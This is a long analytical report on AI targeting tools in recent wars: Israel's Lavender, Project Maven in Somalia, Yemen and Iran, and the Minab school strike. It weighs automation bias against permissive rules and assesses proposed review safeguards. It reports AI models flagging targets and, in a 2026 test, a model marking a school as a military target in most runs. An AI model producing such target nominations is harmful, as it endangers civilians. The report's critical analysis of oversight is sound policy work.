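A very short check doesn't prove automation bias, because an officer ordered to check only a target's sex may do so while distrusting the software. B. seems to have trusted it. He told +972 that he had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But he also said the machine's coldness made the work easier, which isn't a claim about its accuracy. Another source described a protocol under which officers went ahead even when unsure about a particular name, because the results were acceptable on average.

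Kahn and colleagues favour the second explanation. In a footnote to their West Point study, they write that early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. The Post's investigation, the only source they cite, supports their claim about the rules better than their claim about review times. It shows that many reviews took much longer than 20 seconds, but it also reports that some checked only the target's sex and that some strikes had no review. Reviews of about 20 seconds probably did happen, but not in every case.

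Rosen thinks both explanations are true. She considers automation bias "clearly at play", whether or not the 20-second claim is accurate, and also blames Israel's permissive reading of the law. Her evidence for the bias is mostly academic research on other people, though, and in the experiment with Israeli personnel, participants were more reluctant to approve strikes when the intelligence came from AI. A reader commenting on Schneier's post about that study noticed that the study's text repeats the 20-second claim, and wondered whether the participants had behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. That is possible, but the participants were also free to refuse, whereas officers in Gaza reportedly had to treat Lavender's output almost as an order. People who are wary of software may still approve its nominations when they have no choice.

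The two explanations also account for very different numbers of deaths. One officer gave the example of a Hamas member at home with ten civilians. Suppose the army strikes 100 such homes, killing everyone inside, and ten of the targets are misidentified. The strikes kill 1,010 civilians, including the ten misidentified targets. A reviewer who caught all ten mistakes would save 110 of them. The other 900 would die anyway, because the rules allowed those deaths. Misidentifications still matter, but checking the names more carefully would not, by itself, prevent most of the deaths in this example.

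Noah Sylvia of RUSI took a similar view of civilian deaths but doubted that AI had much to do with them. In his early commentary on the Gospel, he thought the military was unlikely to give software so much autonomy. He noted that military lawyers must sign off on every target, and concluded that people had knowingly accepted most of the civilian harm. He partly changed his mind after the Lavender reports. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* acknowledges that the reports challenged many assumptions, and argues that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders. Two years later, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) still described the Gospel and Lavender as systems discussed in media reports.

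On the published evidence, permissive rules explain more than individual over-reliance on the software does. The casualty limits, the decision to strike people at home and the choice of unguided bombs for junior fighters were human policies. Over-reliance probably contributed where soldiers skipped even the confirmation their orders required. It may also have shaped the rules. If commanders approved the lists because one sample looked good, and then assumed the same 90% accuracy for lists with a lower cut-off, they trusted the software too much and built that mistake into their orders. The software also allowed the military to apply these rules to tens of thousands of people. Before the war, having to prove that each person was a senior member had kept the list to a few dozen.

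### Records that could settle it

The most useful records would be the written orders on how to check a Lavender nomination, with the dates they changed. If the orders required an independent examination throughout, as the IDF maintains, officers who spent 20 seconds on a check were ignoring them, and over-reliance becomes the more likely explanation. If officers were instead ordered to confirm only the target's sex, such brief checks complied with their orders.

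The software's logs may show how long each reviewer had a file open, whether they looked at the original intelligence, and how often they rejected a name. A low rejection rate wouldn't prove much on its own. Cases in which the file contained clear evidence that the phone had changed hands would reveal more. If reviewers opened that evidence and approved the strike anyway, that would suggest automation bias. If they never opened it because nobody required them to, the problem lies more with the rules.

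Assessing the sample check would require separate records of how many names the staff examined, what they counted as a correct match, and whether anyone repeated the check after the cut-off fell. Strike files would show how many civilian deaths officers expected and the limit in force on the day of the strike. Investigators could compare those figures with the names of the dead.

A comparison with targets that human analysts nominated would help most in showing whether officers approved the software's recommendations so quickly because they trusted it. If officers in the same weeks also spent only 20 seconds on each junior fighter the analysts nominated, and accepted the same number of civilian deaths, trust in the software can't be the main reason. If they spent an hour on each of the analysts' nominations and only seconds on the software's, it probably is, unless they had orders to treat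 the two differently.

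## United States operations in Somalia, Yemen and Iran

Israeli officers have described how they approved targets nominated by software in Gaza. Outsiders know less about how US personnel approve such targets, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI and may not always know. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it couldn't determine whether AI had played a part, according to *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), a commentary by a campaigner for binding rules. Most of the evidence on US practice therefore comes from groups that count deaths and from officials who spoke to reporters about one strike, on a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

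### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

Project Maven started in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to search drone video with software. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, describes two main parts. The first is computer vision, in which algorithms trained on large amounts of drone footage and other imagery pick out objects such as vehicles and people in live feeds. The second is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from drones, radar, satellites and written reports on one display. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests about its role, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced it. The Smart System now draws on more than 150 data inputs, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*.

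The evidence from Somalia is about early computer vision and the evidence from Iran is about the whole system several years later, so a finding about one may not apply to the other.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the Smart System in a video that Palantir posted in March 2026. The software identified possible targets, and a user moved them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Lyngaas reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that, according to Stanley, staff used to manually move each detection through eight or nine separate systems.

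People can approve or reject the software's output at several points. An analyst can decide whether the software has labeled a detected object correctly. Staff then develop the object into a target. For Iran, a senior officer had to approve each addition to the strike list, according to Harici, a Turkish news site that relayed a CNN report. A commander then decides whether to attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal decisions.

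That may well be true, but it does not show what each person checks. If the analyst, the senior officer and the commander all read the same Maven entry, none of them has independent information.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's computer vision arrived at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. By then, US forces had been carrying out raids and drone strikes in the country for more than a decade, mainly against the armed group al-Shabaab. On 18 November 2026, Airwars and the news site The Intercept jointly published Shabibi's comparison of the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, and the last row below is derived from them.

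| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average toll per strike accounts for the other 19 or so.

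Maven was meant to help forces find more targets, so it could have caused some of the increase in strikes. But in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed Obama-era rules requiring near certainty before a strike. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

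US strikes in Somalia began to increase sharply after the March directive, before the software was available. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) counts 34 strikes in the last nine months of 2017, more than in the previous five years combined.

Later attack counts also suggest that policy mattered more. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* reports 219 attacks during Trump's first term, 51 during Joe Biden's four years and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. US forces still had Maven under Biden, although they may have used it less in Somalia. Maven might still have made the larger campaigns easier to run.

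The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but the change could be partly chance. If the true rate had stayed the same, a gap at least that wide would appear about a quarter of the time. Looser rules would probably also raise the rate, with or without software.

The death counts depend on which reports a researcher accepts. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived summary, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 and leaves out the weaker reports. The minimums for the four years in Shabibi's comparison add up to 104, more than the archive's minimum for the whole campaign, so the comparison must include reports that the archive excluded or use newer research. US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007.

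The early software may have been inaccurate. Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than higher-profile wars.

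Shabibi claims that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates say it did. He doesn't claim that Maven caused the deaths, and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role while the Pentagon keeps the relevant strikes secret. The figures support his claim, but they don't show that Maven made targeting worse either, since looser rules could have hidden a real improvement. A better comparison would be between the last nine months of 2017, when the new rules applied without Maven, and a period when the same rules applied with it. That would still require a list of the strikes that used the software.

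### The strike at Barisha

Maven's role is known in the case of a US raid in October 2019 on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was aimed at the compound. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Manson's book revealed in 2026 that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack.

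Helicopters hit the vehicle, killing Barakat's friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results, according to Shabibi's version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026).

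The software apparently detected the vehicle correctly. If Barakat's account is accurate, people mistook it for a threat, and they made that judgement with troops on the ground and very little time. Computer vision that detects more vehicles gives commanders more to judge, including some carrying fighters to the battle and others carrying farm workers who would otherwise have driven past unnoticed.

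### Yemen in 2024 and 2025

From January 2024 to January 2025, US and British forces bombed the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, because it was attacking ships in the Red Sea. The United States began a much more intense campaign on 15 March 2025 and ended it on 6 May. Airwars counted at least 224 civilian deaths in those 52 days, nearly as many as the 258 it had recorded from all earlier US action in Yemen since 2002. The 258 includes deaths from two decades of strikes and raids against al-Qaeda as well as from the 2024–25 campaign, so that campaign killed fewer civilians in a year than the later one did in under two months.

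Public evidence about the use of AI comes mainly from the first campaign. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. She said people checked the software's output at every step. CENTCOM had also tried software that recommended an order of attack and the best weapon to use, but it often did worse than staff.

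Nobody has published a comparable account of the 2025 campaign, so the higher death toll can't be attributed to software. The choice of targets explains some of it. In April 2025 a US attack on the Ras Isa fuel port killed more than 80 civilians. CENTCOM said it had attacked the port to cut off the Houthis' fuel and income, so it had not misidentified the target. The dispute was over whether the port was a lawful target and how many deaths were acceptable, and a more accurate classifier would not have settled either question.

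Later that month a strike on a detention centre in Saada killed dozens of African migrants. Aid organisations had visited the site for years, so someone who checked with them could probably have learned what it was. It is unknown whether AI helped select the target.

### The pace of strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than six times the number of strikes Airwars documented in Somalia in the two years after Maven arrived. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) gives nearly 2,000 targets for the first four days, but Hehir says the United States and Israel claimed 4,000 over the same period. The larger figure may include targets struck by Israel. A July commentary, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), puts US strikes in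 Iran at 13,500 and says Maven supported almost all of them. It also reports that the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in March, which is meant to secure its funding.

If the first two figures count the same thing, the first day accounted for about half of the targets in the first four days, which is consistent with a force working through a list prepared in advance. Retired General Michael Kurilla, who led CENTCOM until 2025, said the command had built a system that could "dynamically prosecute" over 1,000 targets every 24 hours, and that his successor was using it in Iran. Although Kurilla was describing dynamic targeting, the first day's list gave staff at least some time to check buildings, which are fixed targets.

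Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, was used in this work. Several sources told CNN that tools such as Claude sifted data far faster than people could and flagged potential targets for commanders. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, cites a March report by The Washington Post that Maven was generating and prioritising targets. At the time, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a legal fight over limits on the military use of Anthropic's models.

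"Flagged" could describe a wide range of roles. Claude might have summarised reports on a site that an analyst had already picked, or proposed sites that nobody had considered. An analyst can check a summary against the original reports more easily than they can check why a model ranked one site above another. Public accounts don't include what staff asked Claude about any particular target, what it answered or how often they rejected its suggestions.

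### The school in Minab

Minab is a city of about 76,000 people near the Strait of Hormuz. Its Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, next to buildings the Guards still used. On the morning of 28 February the school announced it was closing because war had begun. Many parents said they had half an hour or less to collect their children before the first missile hit, between about 11:15 and 11:30.

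A Red Crescent doctor said that the principal then moved pupils to the prayer room and called their parents, and that a second missile hit the room. A teacher who survived said the missiles hit less than a minute apart. Just Security, a US law and policy site, reports that photographs of fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States was known to be using in the war.

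Counts of the dead vary. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported at least 175 deaths and an NPR report on Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults had died, according to Egypt Independent. On 9 April the county prosecutor revised the total from 168 to 156. He listed 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus.

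Airwars (2026) has since identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The counts based on names are probably the most reliable, because rescuers at first could not identify about 40% of the bodies, which made it easy to count someone twice. The figure of 168 children also looks like a mistake, because 168 was the earlier total for all the dead.

### How the school reached the target list

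US military records listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, which it had once been. Builders then added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area appears on Google Earth from 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

Some US analysts noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, summarised by NDTV, that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. But the analysts used a system with no connection to the main targeting database, which kept the old label.

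In late February 2026 the Trump administration ordered a very large opening attack, and staff had to finalise their targets quickly. They entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir said it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding errors in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

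In July, CNN had reported a different failure, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Three sources told CNN that the target-development platform contained automated warnings that intelligence was out of date, and that senior officers ignored the warnings for "expediency". Two of the sources said this contributed directly to the strike.

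Bloomberg's and CNN's accounts seem to conflict, since the same people can't both trust software to warn them and ignore its warnings, but they may describe different people. Senior officers could have seen the warnings and overridden them, and staff later in the process could then have assumed that anything still on the list had passed a check. The warnings may also have come from a different program. The difference matters because the staff in Bloomberg's account showed automation bias by treating the absence of a flag as evidence that the site was military, while the officers in CNN's account received correct automated advice and went ahead anyway.

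The reports about satellite images are also hard to reconcile. NDTV cites a June New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old images, which didn't show the school. Images from early 2019 should have shown it, since the walls and the pitch were there by 2018. The images may have been older than reported or too coarse to show the markings. Or the school may have been visible, and someone expecting a naval facility mistook it for one.

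### What investigators have concluded

Within two weeks of the strike, a preliminary military inquiry found that US forces were responsible and that old data was the main cause. People briefed on it told The New York Times (2026) that they still didn't know who had failed to verify the data. Investigators sent their findings to CENTCOM in April. The Pentagon then delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the main investigation had in effect been complete for months, but a Pentagon spokesperson said it was still under way. The Pentagon has not released the investigation, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

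In the most severe finding published so far, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. They wrote that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. If CNN's account is right, it would help explain why the investigators considered the failure worse than negligence, because an officer who dismisses a warning knows there is something to check.

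### Human error and AI-assisted work

Natali Gbele writes in Völkerrechtsblog that the internal inquiry denied that technology caused the misidentification and called it a human error common in wartime. Gbele argues that human error can't be neatly separated from the software. Verification involves several steps of collecting, analysing and classifying information, so an AI system may shape what the last person believes even if that person makes the final mistake. Software can also quickly spread an old label and make it look more reliable than the record it came from. Gbele concludes that commanders must check the system as well as the target.

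Some history supports the Pentagon's view. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. US staff, working without AI, had located the wrong building, and databases still listed the embassy at its old address. A human team using the same records in 2026 could also have put the school on its list, and software did not cause anyone to leave the 2019 note in a separate system.

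But the inquiry's label doesn't explain why nobody caught the error over the following days. Officials say Maven cut some work from hours to minutes. If an analyst used to spend two hours gathering files on a site, there was at least some chance that one of the files would mention a school. A person who receives the finished entry loses that chance unless someone adds a check to replace it. Gbele wrote in April, before it was clear whether staff had used Maven for this target. Bloomberg's later report that they had strengthens the argument, but it doesn't show that using Maven was why nobody caught the error.

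The available reporting on the school attack suggests that software passed on a human mistake, that some people relied on the software to find such mistakes, and that others dismissed signs of one. Both the software and the people therefore seem to have contributed to the failure. The reporting doesn't establish that AI chose to attack the school.

Better data might not have been enough if software had done the checking. In November 2026 the research company Vals AI gave several language models satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, including one of a playground with children, and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of standard tests, according to Albeu's Albanian report *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*. Results varied a lot between models from different developers.

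Anthropic released that model months after the strike, and asking a model to mark targets may lead it to find some. A fairer test of a checking tool would give the model maps and local records and ask whether a building is civilian. Palantir has reportedly added a checking feature to its software since Minab, which reviews the underlying intelligence again and flags reasons to disqualify a target. Nobody has published error rates for it.

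### Where a reviewer could have stopped the strike

The best opportunity to catch the mistake came during target development, after the site became a candidate target and before a senior officer approved it for the strike list. When Defense Intelligence Agency data is old, intelligence officers are expected to consult the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite images. A reviewer who opened a recent image would have seen a school with its own entrance and a wall between it and the base. Reporters later identified the school from public sources. If the reviewer could refuse the target, or even delay it for a day, the missiles would not have been aimed at the school.

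Such a check was probably feasible. About 42 analysts working eight hours a day could spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets in three days. Staff could have begun with the sites that had a warning about old data or were inside a town. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit planned targets isn't comparable to an urgent response to an attack, especially when a country starts the operation by choice.

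If analysts had been able to correct the main database in 2019, when they noticed the changes, the site would have lost its military label seven years before anyone loaded it into Maven.

Later checks were much less likely to catch the error. A commander approving a long list would have seen the site listed as a naval facility, and the people calculating civilian harm would have had no reason to count pupils there. The no-strike list may not have helped either if it relied on the same records. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, and the rules didn't require one to. The Pentagon had already cut CENTCOM's team for that work from ten people to one. A specialist might have caught the error by looking at a new image or asking what else was on the block, but not by rereading the Maven entry.

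Once the missiles were in flight, live video might have shown the teacher standing in the yard with her preschool class. It is not known whether US forces had a camera over Minab, or whether anyone watching could have diverted a missile. The second missile hit so soon after the first that nobody could have reviewed it separately.

The Minab case also shows a problem with a rule that requires stricter review where many civilians are present. The targeting database didn't record the children, so under a rule that relied on it, the school would have counted as a military site with few civilians inside. Only other information could have triggered the stricter review, such as a current map, a list of schools or the building's location in a city of 76,000 people.

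## Measures proposed to keep review adequate, and the evidence for them

Stricter review in towns needs a trigger that doesn't depend on the target's file, and reviewers who can find errors in it. Lawyers, campaigners, researchers and the Pentagon have proposed ways to provide both. Much of the evidence for these proposals is indirect, coming from accidents that a measure might have prevented or from experiments that tested something similar.

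### Approval by higher rank

Some forces refer a proposed strike to a more senior officer when it is expected to kill more civilians. This may discourage staff from proposing the worst strikes, and the senior officer can order another drone pass or cancel the attack. But a senior reviewer may still approve such strikes, as Rumsfeld did in 2003.

Requiring senior approval for strikes above a casualty limit takes up senior officers' time. A commander who has two hours a day for approvals and spends 15 minutes on each can decide eight. If 30 nominations a day exceed the limit, either the commander has to hurry or the force has to raise the limit, which may then depend more on the commander's available time than on the danger to civilians.

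The rule also fails if staff undercount the residents, because the strike then never reaches the senior officer. A force could instead refer every strike on a building in a town, whatever the estimate, though that would mean many more referrals. Governments can also easily relax such rules. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force, according to more than a dozen current and former national security personnel.

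### A second source

Under a two-source rule, staff can't approve a target until evidence from a different source supports it. Israeli analysts reportedly applied a similar rule to Lavender's predictions until the army cut the requirement from two human sources to one. In the earlier calculation, an independent check removed nearly all the wrong nominations in a district with few fighters, which is a strong reason to adopt such a rule.

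A related measure is to use a red team, a group whose job is to challenge a plan. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm treats red teams as an independent way to avoid misidentifying targets, according to the Pentagon's inspector general (Department of Defense OIG, 2026). A red team can ask where each piece of evidence came from and insist on a second source, though it isn't one itself.

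Both measures take time. The Army's first revived red-team course lasted nearly six weeks in 2023, and the Army later dropped the training for lack of money. Finding a local contact who knows the garage might take a day, and may be impossible in a district under enemy control. Informants can also lie or settle scores. Sources that look separate may share an origin, as in the Tornado shoot-down.

### Expiry dates

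A target file could lock after a set period, so that nobody can approve a strike until an analyst has rechecked the site. The Minab strike is the clearest argument for this. It also supports using a lock rather than a warning, if CNN's sources are right that senior officers dismissed warnings about old data.

If a force has 10,000 files and each check takes an hour, checking every file once a year would take about six full-time analysts. If 3,000 of the files are for sites in towns and analysts check those every three months, the force would need about eleven. A large military can staff this, provided the analysts do the checks before a war starts.

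Expiry needs to work differently for no-strike lists than for target files. When a target file expires, the building comes off the target list, which protects the people inside. If a no-strike entry expired in the same way, a hospital would lose its protection because nobody had renewed its entry. It would be safer to keep every entry in force and put an expiry date on the list as a whole, after which staff couldn't use it to clear a strike until someone had checked for new clinics and schools.

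An expiry date on a target file can fail if reviewers have no new information. The 2022 plan called for real-time mapping of where civilians are, and the Pentagon made the Defense Intelligence Agency responsible for analysing the civilian environment. But the inspector general found that the regional commands' intelligence products did not yet include this knowledge. An expiry date can also fail if an analyst renews the file without checking it, or if a rocket crew leaves months before the file expires.

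### Minimum review times and daily caps

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks that June, asks states to keep the speed and scale of these systems within their users' cognitive capacities. It also says that a force that chooses a method which leaves too little time to verify targets can't use that lack of time as an excuse for hasty checks. This is an advocacy group's reading of the law, but it follows naturally from the duty to do everything feasible.

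A force could set a minimum time per nomination or a maximum number per day. For the four reviewers in the earlier example, a cap of 64 a day takes the same total time as a 30-minute minimum. The cap is probably the better rule because it lets them spend ten minutes on a launcher in open desert and two hours on a block of flats. Either rule would leave some nominations unchecked on a busy day, and commanders would want exceptions for emergencies. Reviewers might also let the extra time pass without using it to question the software.

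In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) doubts that requiring human involvement makes systems safe, and warns that it can increase the mental load on people already under stress. She cites F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy tells to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer sets the angle better than they can. She would rely more on testing, doctrine and training.

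The catapult launch example shows that human control can make a task more dangerous. But these launches are nearly the same every time, and engineers can test the computer on thousands of them. Buildings in a crowded district vary far more, and a force may never learn whether the software was right about a particular building.

### Judging before seeing the software's answer

A reviewer could look at the video and messages and record a judgement before the software displays its own. The West Point cadets did this and seldom followed wrong advice. But every participant answered first, so the experiment couldn't measure how much this helped. The research on ambulance crews also suggests that answering first helps.

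If the first look takes ten minutes, 100 nominations a day would add nearly 17 hours of work, enough to require about two more reviewers. The measure also reduces the speed that forces buy the software for.

A reviewer who has nothing useful to look at will only record a guess. Analysts also know that a garage has a file only because the software or a colleague thinks it is suspicious. The force could make their first judgement more independent by mixing in files on ordinary garages that nobody has nominated, but this would take additional time.

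### Practice on wrong recommendations

Reliable software encourages complacency in reviewers. Trainers could counter this by giving reviewers deliberately wrong recommendations and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. The exercises should also include correct recommendations that look odd at first, or reviewers may learn to reject whatever the software suggests.

The Joint Special Operations Command developed its own training about bias and made it part of mission rehearsals and preparation for deployment. The inspector general wants other commands to have standardised training too, partly because most of them have not carried out strikes recently and have had to develop much of their training themselves. A lecture about bias is easier to organise than practice at catching mistakes, but a commander cannot use it to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch.

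The effect of one exercise may fade after months of sound recommendations. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fake images of weapons into screeners' X-ray scans. A targeting staff could do the same with false nominations, as long as the system prevented them from reaching an aircraft. Five a day at 30 minutes each would take up about a third of one reviewer's shift and produce 50 results in ten days. If reviewers caught 35, the true share they catch of errors of that kind would probably lie between 56% and 81%. That would give commanders a rough value for *c*, the chance that a check catches an error, though real errors may be harder to spot than invented ones.

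### Logs of what the reviewer saw

A log can record which images and messages a reviewer opened, how old they were, what the software recommended and what the reviewer decided. Human Rights Watch asks for systems to be traceable. According to the essay in War on the Rocks, investigators of the 2021 Kabul strike could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed, so others could learn from it, but such a reconstruction is impossible if nobody can follow how software reached a nomination.

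Logging takes almost none of the reviewer's time, but it needs secure storage and someone to read the logs. It can't save anyone in the first mistaken strike. A record that a file was open for ten minutes doesn't prove that anyone read it, and officers who expect investigators to read the log may open every document just so the log shows they did.

Logs are most useful if a force can connect them to records of who died. The Pentagon was building a common database of civilian harm, due for first use in October 2025, but the Army stopped paying for it. Users who tested the database had already found it unusable, so it might have missed that date anyway. In May 2026, the top US commander for the war in Iran said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals (The Intercept, 2026).

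### Barring some uses in populated areas

The ICRC wants to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots go further on decision support, calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions anywhere until states put safeguards in place.

Banning AI targeting software would avoid relying on a tired reviewer to catch its errors, but it would also remove tools that find buried launchers or might detect a child walking into a courtyard. People working without AI struck the wrong car in Kabul, so a ban would help civilians only if the software makes targeting worse or makes many more strikes possible. If the ban covered only AI used "as the basis for" a decision, an analyst who read an AI summary and then nominated a garage as a target could say that the decision rested on human judgement.

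A narrower ban might cover only the uses that reviewers find hardest to check, such as scoring residents on how much they resemble known fighters. Software that compares satellite images could remain in use, since an analyst can look at the same images.

### Fixed casualty thresholds

Shany and Shereshevsky's proposal aims to limit the number of lawful strikes, not to catch errors. In a post about autonomous weapons, they point out that critics can't rule out that machines will one day comply with the law. For strikes that depend on decision-support software, Shereshevsky describes two possible rules. The law could presume a strike illegal if civilian harm would exceed a fixed threshold, or it could permit such strikes only against high-value targets.

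The army's limits in Gaza show that a force can apply numerical limits like these quickly. But the army set its own limits and reportedly raised one that was preventing too many strikes. A limit set in law would be harder to change from week to week.

A threshold for civilian deaths in each strike would limit the total less than it seems to. In the earlier example of 50 lawful strikes a day that each killed two civilians, a threshold of five would stop none of them. Limiting strikes to high-value targets would reduce the total more, but as Shereshevsky acknowledges, someone has to decide what counts as high value. An army that wanted more strikes would presumably define the term broadly.

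The main objection is that thresholds may reward fighters for mixing with civilians. With a threshold of five, a rocket crew in a house with three neighbours can be attacked, but if it moves to a block with eight, an attack is presumed unlawful. Ordinary proportionality also gives fighters some reason to stay near civilians, but a valuable target can justify more harm, and fighters can't know how many neighbours would be enough to rule out an attack, as they could with a published threshold. Shereshevsky accepts that the proposal would succeed only if it doesn't reward fighters in this way.

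Treating the number as a presumption helps a little, because a commander could still try to justify an exceptional strike. Strikes that don't use the software would also stay under the existing law, but staff could evade the rule by finding the garage with software and then recording it as an analyst's discovery.

*Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from the Dutch research institute HCSS, describes how complex ethical and legal judgements become numeric thresholds in this kind of warfare. A legal ceiling is meant to restrain attacks, but it could reinforce the habit of reducing these judgements to numbers. The Israeli experiment on AI and collateral damage doesn't show whether a ceiling would do so, because it tested how people respond to a source of intelligence, not to a limit.

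### The Pentagon's civilian-harm plan

Several of these measures need a permanent staff, and the United States began to build one. In August 2022 the Pentagon published a plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions to be completed by September 2025. The plan included better information about civilians, work on cognitive bias and misidentification, and standardized investigations. Congress separately required a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which opened in 2023 to provide research and training. The center trained 212 people from military commands and other agencies, according to The Intercept (2026).

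By February 2025, the Pentagon had mostly completed six or seven of the objectives (the inspector general's report gives both figures). Progress had been slow even with political support. Fourteen or fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the committee in charge didn't say which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, the month of its last meeting.

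The new leadership moved to close the civilian-protection programme. In early 2025, Hegseth asked commanders to choose between cutting 65% of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and abolishing the programme, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Nine chose the 65% cut, the option that kept the most staff, and two asked to keep everything. US Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets, and said it needed at least nine of its 16 staff. The programme still shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen, with one left at Central Command.

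The Department of Defense inspector general concluded in May 2026 that the Pentagon had not fully implemented any of the plan's 11 objectives and might not be complying with a policy that federal law requires. The Joint Staff had standardised the words analysts use for confidence, but not how confident they must be before an officer can treat a target as positively identified. Two commands could both call their confidence "moderate" and disagree on whether that is enough to attack. The Joint Staff replied that the plan did not require it to set such a threshold. The inspector general had issued a separate advisory on targeting terms in February, but it is classified.

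The Pentagon rejected the report's main recommendation, a plan for complying with the law, and said the centre still had full-time staff. At a hearing that week, the Army secretary attributed some of the disruption to reorganisation, and a senior Democrat told him the department was breaking the law (Military Times, *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, 2026). The Intercept reported that the centre's former head of harm assessments called the report a "whitewash".

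In April 2026, a senior Pentagon official proposed restoring 70 full-time posts and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. Defense One reported in August that a partial revival could come soon. In September, though, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian-protection group it had helped found (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

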